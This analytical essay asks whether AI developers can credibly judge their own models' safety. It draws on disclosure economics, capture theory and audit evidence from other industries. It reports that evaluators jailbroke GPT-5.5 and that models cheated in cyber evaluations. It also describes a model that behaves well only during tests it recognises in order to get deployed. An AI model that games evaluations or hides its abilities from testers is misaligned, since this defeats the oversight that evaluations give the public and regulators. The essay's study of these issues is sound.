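# Can one institution credibly both build frontier AI and judge its safety?

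## Three ways to organise building and judging

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train most of them, and some state-backed laboratories also train large models. A model that can debug software or explain a chemistry paper may also be able to help someone break into a network or make a poison. People therefore run safety evaluations, which test models before and after release for abilities and tendencies that could do serious harm. A verdict is the conclusion a tester publishes from an evaluation, for example that "the risk is very low".

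The institution that trained a model (its developer) often also runs the evaluations and publishes the verdict. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies know their models from the inside but have an interest in the answer, while outsiders may have no such interest but often see too little of a model to assess its risks. How much this matters depends on what evaluators do and where a developer's interest could affect their work.

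### An evaluation from start to finish

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2024, describes the procedure in detail. AISI is a government body that tests models but does not build them. In spring 2026 it tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.5, a model from the American company OpenAI, and that test can serve as the running example.

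Evaluators first choose a risk. AISI's list includes chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, and systems that act on their own in ways that escape human oversight. For each risk, the evaluators try to write down a path to harm: who the attacker is, what stands in their way, and which of those obstacles a model could remove. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the test prompts should read as if one wrote them. Ideally, the evaluators also set a threshold in advance for what counts as an alarming result.

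Next they need access. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, or the chance to train the model further on the evaluators' own data. White-box access opens the internal workings in full. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that a tester also needs information (about training data, safeguards and the developer's own test results) and time. They combine depth of access with information in three levels:

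- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information.

Definitions of these access levels differ slightly. Charnock and colleagues count a view of the model's raw written reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. A single label can also cover differences that matter a great deal in practice. AISI puts great weight on getting a "helpful-only" version, one that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, because otherwise a tester may mistake a refusal for ignorance. Charnock and colleagues count that version as black-box access, so one tester with black-box access may have it while another does not.

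The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. Evaluators try different prompts, give the model software tools, train it further on similar tasks and work around its safeguards. For GPT-5.5, the AI Security Institute (AISI) used 95 narrow hacking tasks in four tiers of difficulty, plus simulated attacks with many steps, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap on the computing power a model may use on a task changes its measured ability, so a low score can mean only that the evaluators stopped too early. Too little calendar time can also produce a low score. AISI's automated tests take a few days, but its deepest tier, in which full teams of experts probe the model and sometimes test how much it helps human volunteers, can take several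 weeks. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Evaluators still have to interpret raw scores, so they compare them with baselines such as the performance of human experts, novices, or earlier models. They also read transcripts of what the model did, because software bugs sometimes block a model from solving a task it could otherwise solve, as the AI Security Institute has found. A task marked "solved" may also not show the skill it was supposed to measure, because models sometimes cheat. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

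Someone then reaches a verdict from the interpreted results. AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from end to end. This verdict is about the model's ability. To conclude that the risk is acceptable, somebody also has to judge the safeguards, the likely attackers, and how much risk is tolerable. AISI held in 2024 that the science was too young to certify any system as safe.

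The testers then usually publish part of what they found. A developer reports its tests in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, and sometimes argues in a longer risk report that the remaining risk is acceptable. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), said it would publish only a selection of its results and keep its methods confidential, so that nobody could game the tests.

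The last step is to decide on release and make any repairs. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The evaluation probably made the product safer, but it left the public without an outside verdict on the final safeguards.

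### The three arrangements

A state laboratory, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a government-backed research body that both trains and evaluates AI models. Its evaluators can, in principle, see everything its builders see. The laboratory does not need to please shareholders, but a government that pays for a national model may want it to succeed as much as an investor would.

In a company, an internal safety team evaluates the company's models and advises on their release, while executives decide. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) write in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study that Google supported, that such teams see more deeply into the system than outsiders do, but that pace and commercial pressure may still leave them with blind spots. Companies also invite outside evaluators, non-government organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. A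 few of these now place staff inside the company as embedded evaluators, still at the company's invitation.

A government institute evaluates models but does not build them. AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States test companies' models under voluntary agreements, often before release. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that AISI assessed between 2023 and 2025. The institute reports its findings to the company, which can choose whether to act on them.

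The table shows the typical division of labour. A company that gives an institute access to its models keeps its own safety team, so the team and the institute duplicate much of the work in the last column.

| Step | State laboratory | Company with an internal safety team | Government institute testing by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk | Laboratory staff, within the state's priorities | Safety team, under the company's own policy | Institute, for its own tests |
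| Getting access | Evaluators are already inside | Evaluators are already inside, within limits that managers set | Institute asks, company grants |
| Drawing out full ability | Laboratory's evaluators | Safety team, with help from the model's builders | Institute, with technical advice from the company |
| Interpreting the result | Laboratory's evaluators | Safety team | Institute, using the company's results for calibration where it shares them |
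| Reaching a verdict | Laboratory | Company | Institute on what it tested, company on the overall risk |
| Publishing | Laboratory | Company, in a system card or risk report | Institute publishes a selection, company may cite it |
| Deciding on release | Laboratory's leaders or the public body above them | Company's executives | Company's executives |

### Being right and being believable

Credibility is how far a reader who cannot see the evidence is justified in relying on a verdict. It is easily confused with accuracy. Suppose a company's honest and capable safety team spends two months trying to get a new model to help with a nerve agent, and the model fails at every step that matters. The company then publishes a single, true sentence saying that the risk is very low.

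Suppose a reader believes that one such model in ten is dangerous, and expects companies to publish that sentence about every safe model and nine in ten of the dangerous ones. Out of a hundred models, 90 safe ones and 9 dangerous ones would carry it. A model with the sentence attached would then have a 9 in 99 chance of being dangerous, about 9 per cent. The reader started at 10 per cent, and so learns almost nothing from even a correct verdict. If the reader had good grounds to expect the judge to pass only one dangerous model in ten, the chance would fall to 1 in 91, about 1.1 per cent. The model and the quality of the team's work are the same in both cases. The chances differ because of what the reader knows about how the judge would have behaved had the model been dangerous.

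Conversely, a respected body with no stake in the outcome can miss a model's problems after a week of black-box access, and people may still trust its conclusion.

Judging a model's safety correctly depends heavily on access and expertise. The expertise includes both skill in evaluating AI models and knowledge of the relevant field, such as virology or network security. Companies do not have all of this expertise. State bodies can draw on secret information about real attackers, which AISI names as one of its own advantages. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can run rigorous evaluations. Readers therefore have few places to get a second opinion.

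Credibility depends more on the judge's independence from the developer's money and from its control over staff, questions and publication. A judge can be independent in some of these ways but not others. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose the supposedly external auditor, paid for the work, set its scope and in some cases could veto unfavourable findings. Financial independence alone can be hard to achieve. Other industries treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's annual fees, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that evaluators could stay under such a limit when so few companies build frontier models.

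Capture is a judge's steady drift towards serving the interests of those it judges, and it can happen without bribery or bad faith. An evaluator paid the same fee whatever it finds may still sense that its next invitation depends on its findings. Formal independence at the start of a relationship is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator will still be independent ten years later.

Brundage and colleagues turn these ideas into a scale of four assurance levels, which grade how far a sceptic may lean on an audit:

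- At the lowest level, auditors work for a few weeks and take the company's statements largely at face value. They can catch glaring problems.
- At the second, they gather direct evidence over months and can detect cherry-picked results, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.
- The third involves years of monitoring, and even so a reader who thinks the company would exploit any chance to cheat should not rely on it when the stakes are very high.
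- Only the fourth is meant to rule out serious deception.

In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. By that standard, no audit available then could have satisfied a determined sceptic. In polls they cite, Americans preferred independent experts to company self-assessment, and even to direct government testing. But these polls measure trust, and people can trust a judge who has not earned it.

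### Who tests, who decides, who can stop a release

Debates about "independent oversight" often conflate these three questions. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) runs tests, but its 2024 statement disclaims responsibility for release decisions and adds that the institute is not a regulator. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* likewise presents its findings as helping companies make their own deployment decisions. Putting a government body in charge of some tests therefore doesn't change who holds the other two powers.

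Deciding also involves setting the standard. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI companies use their own thresholds and respond differently when a model crosses one. Some halt development or withhold the model, while others apply stricter safeguards. In American aviation, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. An AI company can hire testers who make no mistakes and still release a model that a regulator with a stricter threshold would have held back.

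Stopping a release against the developer's wishes takes someone above the developer's managers, such as a board, or someone outside with legal authority, such as a regulator or a court. An internal safety team that can only advise cannot do it, and neither can an institute that tests by agreement. Even a successful stop may come late, because developers often use their most advanced systems internally before any public release.

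### The case for combining the roles and the case for separating them

People who build a model know where to look for problems, because they have seen it at every stage of training and know which safeguards are fragile. They can also start testing months before an outsider could receive a copy. Speed matters because models keep changing, and Charnock and colleagues concede that the version an outsider tests over 20 business days may differ too much from the version the developer releases. Insiders can also repair what they find and then test the repair, a step that AISI's work on GPT-5.5 did not reach. Giving more people deep access also increases the security risk. A skilled tester may be able to use word probabilities alone to work out secret details of a model's size and architecture.

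Those who would separate the roles start from incentives, which formal models can make precise. A developer wants to ship, and Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. They add that even without financial pressure, close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts, while outsiders bring fresh suspicion and methods the insiders did not think of. Some evidence suggests that outside testing works, since AISI and CAISI have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Outsiders who see several companies can also compare them, which no internal team can do.

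Few people on either side want to abolish internal testing. The two sides disagree over whether insiders' verdicts can ever be enough on their own. Independence is hard to create inside a company. Brundage and colleagues regard even an internal audit department, which has some distance from the product teams, as too dependent to give credible assurance alone. Access looks easier to give to outsiders, since a company can issue an auditor with a monitored laptop and a temporary account. But the company can also take these back, so an evaluator who hopes to return next year has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

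## What theory predicts when the builder is also the judge

Since about 1980, economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows how good a product is, buyers do not, and the seller decides what to tell them. Here the developer is the seller, and the public and its regulators are the buyers. The theory predicts that under certain conditions the seller will reveal everything, making an independent judge unnecessary, but frontier AI fails at least one of those conditions.

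### Why silence should count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may not lie, and anyone can count the apples after the sale. But the seller may stay silent or say something vague, such as "at least six".

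A seller with 100 apples in the box will say so, because any weaker claim would fetch a lower price. Buyers who hear nothing can therefore rule out 100. That leaves a seller with 99 apples with the best box among the silent sellers, so that seller gains by speaking up. The same reasoning applies to 98, and so on down, until only the seller of an empty box has no reason to speak. "At least six" must likewise mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Economists call this unravelling. It works even for a monopolist who will never see the customer again, the seller Grossman thought had the strongest reason to mislead.

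Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of his data but cannot falsify any. Buyers respond with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, so he does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom meant the argument to cover regulated firms too.

Suppose everyone knows that a developer has tested whether its new model can help people make biological weapons. The developer would publish reassuring results, so if the system card omits the results, readers can infer that they were bad. The developer foresees this and publishes even mediocre results. If this argument is right, a law against lying provides enough oversight.

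The argument requires claims that a third party can check easily. Grossman contrasts a count of oranges with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify because "best" has no precise meaning. "The risk is very low" has some of the same vagueness. Milgrom pointed to a deeper difficulty. In his model, buyers must be able to verify both the product data and the seller's statement that "I have reported everything I know."

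### Outsiders do not know which tests a developer ran

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt their firm's earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether the managers have any information to release. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), this and later work generally shows that unravelling fails when the audience is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it lacks evidence.

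Suppose that one model in five is unsafe and that a certain test would always reveal it. If readers are sure that the developer ran the test, they can infer from its silence that the model is unsafe. Now suppose they think there is only an even chance that it ran the test. Of 100 models, 50 go untested, and 10 of those are unsafe. Of the 50 tested models, another 10 are unsafe, and the developer withholds those results while publishing the 40 good ones. That leaves 60 models with no published result, of which 20 are unsafe. Readers who see no result therefore raise their estimate that the model is unsafe from 20 per cent to 33 per cent, whereas a published bad result would raise it to 100 per cent, so a developer with a bad result prefers to say nothing.

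Frontier AI looks much more like this second case. Readers of a system card know that the team ran some tests, but they usually cannot independently find out how many, or on which versions of the model. Milgrom showed that when a buyer can take in only a few of a salesman's observations, the salesman will report the most favourable ones. A buyer who knows how many observations exist can correct for this by assuming that each missing one is no better than the worst one reported. Someone who reads ten reassuring results in a system card cannot make that correction without knowing whether the team ran ten tests or forty.

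A firm can also have a good reason to stay silent. Dye's analysis deliberately excludes proprietary information, meaning information whose release could change a firm's earnings. A lot of safety evidence is proprietary in this sense, so readers of a safety report can't tell whether an omission protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result.

Knowing that a result exists is useful even without seeing it. Dye showed in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that a firm becomes willing to disclose worse news as investors become more likely to know whether it has news to disclose. An outsider who could confirm only which tests a developer had completed would therefore put pressure on it to publish the results. A compulsory public register of tests would do the same, but it would also give developers a reason to run fewer of the tests they might fail.

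### How judges come to serve the people they judge

The discussion so far has covered sellers that make claims about their own products. Theories of capture are about another party that stands between the developer and the public, such as a safety team or a government institute.

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A small industry has a lot to gain from a favourable rule, while the cost is spread so thinly over everyone else that few people bother to fight it. The article became the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter about it that the phrase never appears there.

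Stigler's main example was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. The limits tended to be stricter where rail journeys were short, which is where trucks competed hardest, and looser where farmers owned many trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek to control the entry of new rivals. Large AI developers might similarly welcome compulsory testing if it cost too much for smaller companies.

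*The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a working paper by Laffont and Tirole (1988; journal version 1991), models regulation as a hierarchy with three levels: a firm, an agency that watches it, and a Congress that relies on the agency's reports. The agency investigates the firm's costs and, with some fixed probability, learns the truth. Otherwise it learns nothing. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it has learned and claim to have found nothing, and Congress cannot tell whether that claim is true. A statement that evaluators "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability is ambiguous in the same way, since they may have found nothing or hidden what they found.

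The firm will reward the agency for staying silent, though seldom with cash. Laffont and Tirole list the hope of a later job in the industry, personal friendships, and the industry not criticising the agency in public. Such favours are worth less to the agency's staff than they cost the firm. Suppose hiding a finding is worth $10 million to the firm, and the firm must spend two dollars to give the staff one dollar's worth of benefit. The staff can then gain at most $5 million worth of benefit by staying silent. Congress can protect itself by rewarding the staff with more than that for reporting bad news, or by changing the rules so that the firm has less than $10 million at stake. Laffont and Tirole found that the best response to the threat of capture is to reduce how much the firm has at stake.

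A developer can influence its own safety team more cheaply than it can influence an outside evaluator. It can promote or sideline team members quite openly, so a dollar's worth of influence costs it little more than a dollar. The favour it can offer a government institute is access to its next model.

A regulator can be captured without receiving any favours. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes a regulator who can either pay for an accurate study or accept a less accurate one from the firm for free. The government can see that a study exists but cannot judge its quality, so it pays the regulator the same amount either way. The regulator saves money by passing on the firm's study, and the firm profits from its inaccuracy. In one of the paper's examples, the Swedish electricity regulator, which oversaw 180 distributors, endorsed rules on service quality in 2001 that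 the industry's association had written. Parliament later pressed for independent rules, but the regulator's proposal still drew on the industry's structure and amounts. An AI institute with few staff and a tight deadline would face a similar temptation if it already had a developer's results. Agrell and Gautier think this form of capture is common, and they describe the evidence for the better-known "revolving door" between regulators and industry as weak.

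Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars diagnose capture far too readily. They object to Stigler's practice of inferring a rule's purpose from who gained by it, because almost any rule benefits somebody. They also discuss an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to keep the new federal railway commission, since such bodies lean towards the industry's view as they age. Later writers treated the letter as proof of capture, but it proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted it.

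Carpenter and Moss ask for three things before anyone alleges capture:

- an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong;
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Suppose a government institute drops a hacking test a month after a developer complains about it. The timing is suspicious, but the institute may have dropped the test because every recent model passes it, so it no longer distinguishes between them. An allegation of capture would have to rule out that explanation. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a strict standard will miss some real cases. It also excludes a safety team that has absorbed its colleagues' optimism, because nobody set out to influence the team. The team's safety judgments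 still become less reliable, and a ban on favours would not help.

They add that capture comes in degrees. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it.

### A worked example

A dangerous model can receive a clear verdict, meaning a published finding of no serious problem, in two ways. The test may miss the danger, or it may catch the danger and the bad news may never come out. Three numbers are enough to describe this:

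- p is the chance, before any testing, that the model is unsafe.
- s is the chance that the test detects the danger if the model is unsafe.
- r is the chance that the judge reports a bad finding.

Assume that the test never raises a false alarm, and that the judge gives a clear verdict whenever it does not report a bad finding. An unsafe model then gets a clear verdict with probability 1 − sr, and a safe model always gets one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

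P(unsafe given a clear verdict) = p(1 − sr) / [p(1 − sr) + (1 − p)]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are unsafe (p = 0.2). An insider with excellent access detects 180 of them (s = 0.9) but reports only half of those findings (r = 0.5). The insider therefore clears 110 unsafe models along with the 800 safe ones, so 12.1 per cent of the models it clears are unsafe. An outsider with poorer access detects only 120 unsafe models (s = 0.6) but reports them all (r = 1). It clears 80 unsafe models along with the 800 safe ones, so 9.1 per cent of the models it clears are unsafe. The outsider's clear verdict is more reliable, even though the insider detects 60 more unsafe models.

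| Judge | s | r | Risk left after a clear verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider, reports 30 per cent of bad findings | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.4% |
| Insider, reports half | 0.9 | 0.5 | 12.1% |
| Insider, reports two thirds | 0.9 | 0.67 | 9.1% |
| Insider, reports everything | 0.9 | 1 | 2.4% |
| Outsider, reports everything | 0.6 | 1 | 9.1% |
| Outsider, reports half | 0.6 | 0.5 | 14.9% |

Access raises s, and independence raises r. Only their product enters the formula, so a high value of one cannot make up for a very low value of the other. If the insider who reports half of the bad findings got a perfect test, the remaining risk would fall only from 12.1 to 11.1 per cent. If that insider kept the old test but reported 60 per cent of bad findings, it would fall to 10.3 per cent. Outsiders are not automatically better, since one whose contract lets the developer block half of the bad findings leaves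 more risk than the insider who reports half. Embedded evaluators are an attempt to raise both s and r, and with s = 0.8 and r = 0.9 they would leave a risk of 6.5 per cent. Only evidence can show whether working inside a company gradually lowers r.

The calculation also illustrates weak capture. Even the insider who buries half of the bad findings cuts the reader's risk from 20 per cent to 12.1 per cent, and abolishing internal testing because it is biased would lose that reduction.

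But readers do not know r. If they know only that the insider's r lies between 0.3 and 1, the remaining risk could be anything from 15.4 to 2.4 per cent. Someone betting on a single verdict needs only a best guess at the average. If every value in that range seems equally likely, the average is 0.65 and the remaining risk is 9.4 per cent, almost the same as the outsider's. But if r is low for one verdict, it is probably low for the same judge's other verdicts too, so the errors accumulate. A regulator that has to keep the risk below 10 per cent can accept the outsider's verdict if it knows that the outsider reports everything, but it cannot safely accept the insider's. A company that would never have hidden anything may therefore still gain from giving up control over publication, because readers could then rule out low values of r.

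### What the formula leaves out

Reputation could push r up. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) builds on a theory that sellers keep quality high to protect their profits from future sales. The same motive could keep a developer honest if its expected loss from exposure is greater than its gain from concealment. If hiding a finding is worth $1 billion and the chance of exposure is one in ten, exposure would have to cost the developer more than $10 billion. Reputation should work fairly well for faults that users run into every day, such as invented facts. It is much weaker against a rare catastrophe, which may come years later or leave no trace of which model helped.

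A judge's concern for its own reputation can even lower r. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* summarises a theory in which firms complain loudly about tough decisions and stay quiet about generous ones. Regulators who are unsure of their own information then tend to be generous, because a public row could make them look incompetent.

Accepting liability could also make a developer's safety claims credible. Grossman argued that when nobody can verify a product's quality but anybody can see it break down, the seller will offer a full warranty. Buyers who dislike risk value complete cover, so they infer that a seller who offers less expects to gain at their expense. A developer that accepted full liability for disasters would be making a similar promise. Unlike a broken car, though, a disaster may mostly hurt people who never bought the product, and the damage could exceed the company's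 assets.

Insurance could fill part of that gap. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals to let developers choose and pay the private bodies that certify them. It argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk has its own money at stake. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot of the certification approach, which lets the state approve up to five such bodies. An insurer would have a strong reason to assess the risk accurately, but it would still need access, and it would have little past data for pricing a catastrophe.

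Reputation and liability do little to prevent honest self-deception. Suppose a team sees an alarming result, decides that a software bug caused it, and moves on. The team has hidden nothing and doesn't expect to be caught, so the threat of punishment has little effect. In the formula, this could count as a lower s or a lower r, and the reader is equally badly off either way. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who selects and pays the judge may help more.

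The AI model itself can also lower s, the chance that testing exposes an unsafe model. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats an evaluation as a game between an evaluator and an AI system that may have goals of its own. In the simplest version, the system gains only if the evaluator allows it into use, where it can act as it prefers. It therefore has an incentive to behave well during any test it can recognise. Suppose an unsafe model recognises, and behaves well in, half of the tests that would otherwise have exposed it. The insider's s then falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Even if the company reports its results honestly, the remaining risk is 12.1 per cent, the same as if it had hidden half of its bad findings.

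Finally, an evaluator who chooses the tests can mislead without hiding any results. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Thirty defendants in 100 are guilty, so with no evidence the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor picks an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and reports every result truthfully. An incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The prosecutor wins 60 cases out of 100, even though the judge knows how the investigation worked.

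A developer could do the same with a safety test. Suppose that one model in five is unsafe and that a regulator will accept a remaining risk of 10 per cent. A test that passes every safe model and misses 44 per cent of the unsafe ones just meets that requirement, so the developer has no reason to pay for a better one. The developer can also focus its tests on the risks where it expects to do well. If half of the unsafe models are dangerous only in biology and the developer tests only for hacking, an s of 0.9 on hacking gives an s of 0.45 overall.

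DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what to measure, and that a public authority could make those tests more informative by raising the pass standard. In the example, a regulator that accepted only 5 per cent would force the developer to find a test that catches 79 per cent of unsafe models instead of 56 per cent.

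## Evidence from other industries

Nobody has measured r, the share of bad findings that a judge reports, for any AI developer. Researchers have measured something close to it in a few other fields, either by checking the judge's work against a second reading or by comparing judges who examined the same thing but were paid by different parties.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep the same client for only three years in a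 row. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had achieved little. Factories that disclosed what they paid for an audit had spent about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

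The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Working with the regulator, the researchers picked about half of them at random and changed the rules for their audits in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements.
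- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect rechecks. For soot and dust, the auditors had reported 73 per cent of plants as just under the legal limit and 7 per cent as above it. The colleges found 19 per cent just under and 59 per cent above. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent.

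These figures give a rough value for r if we assume that auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was within it. Under the old rules, about 44 readings in 100 were over the limit and auditors reported only 15 or 16 of them, so r was about 0.35. About one in three reports that a pollutant was within the limit was wrong. Under the new rules, r rose to about 0.86, and about one in twelve such reports was wrong.

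In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once. They reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the reform did not work just by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, those plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 per cent. The effect's size depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

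The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator's records suggest that more honest reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to punish the plant. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was over ten times.

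Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show which part caused the improvement. There are some hints that the accuracy bonus and the rechecks both mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, and auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked became more accurate even at plants under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have done much without the rechecks, since auditors could have kept the extra money without improving their work. The experiment therefore does not support the common claim that stopping AI developers from paying their evaluators would be enough.

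According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, the regulator approved a permanent version in 2012, with random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academics, and put it into force in January 2015. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since made random assignment part of India's national audit rules, though it left the fees to later guidelines. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

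### Experts who believed they were objective

Auditors who record a measurement they never took presumably do so knowingly, but evaluators can also be biased without knowing it. In American courts, psychologists and psychiatrists testify about how likely a sex offender is to offend again, and one side usually hires them. Prosecution experts might give higher risk scores because lawyers pick experts whose views they like, or because working for one side changes how an expert reads a file.

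Daniel Murrie and colleagues separated these explanations in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They offered experienced experts a free two-day workshop if they agreed to do paid work afterwards on what they were told was a large batch of case files. The experts returned some weeks later and met a real lawyer. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, but all 108 scored the same four files (Association for Psychological Science, *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*).

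The prosecution's experts tended to give higher risk scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal curve, a gap that large puts the average prosecution score above about 80 per cent of the defence scores. On a psychopathy checklist scored from 0 to 40, the gap averaged about three points in the three main cases. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that when the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairs.

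According to Murrie, not every expert was biased, and most people in the field try to be objective. Still, a brief meeting and one payment were enough to shift the average. Members of an AI company's safety team work with their colleagues for years and often own shares in the company.

Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* points out that the effect was weaker on a second instrument, the Static-99R, which leaves less to the expert's judgment. If the same holds for AI, a count of solved hacking tasks should suffer less from this kind of bias than a paragraph concluding that the overall risk is low. This is a guess by analogy, since the experiment did not involve AI evaluators.

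Some distance from the business side may also help, even within one company. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a credit rating agency's ratings of complicated bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades.

### Drug companies that test their own drugs

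Drug companies run or pay for an estimated 70 per cent of clinical trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to find that the product worked, so if 50 in 100 other studies found this, we would expect about 64 in 100 sponsored studies to do so. Sponsored studies were also 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate in quality and for the second as low. They found only four papers on reported harms, too few to settle whether sponsorship affects those results.

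The usual quality checks did not detect the bias. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard measures of method, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. A reader who checked only whether an AI company's tests followed good procedure could be similarly misled.

A weakness of Cochrane's comparison is that companies may choose to test better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoids this problem by comparing psychiatric trials of the same drugs with different funders. For instance, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor came out ahead of its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth paid for, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its maker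 sponsored the trial.

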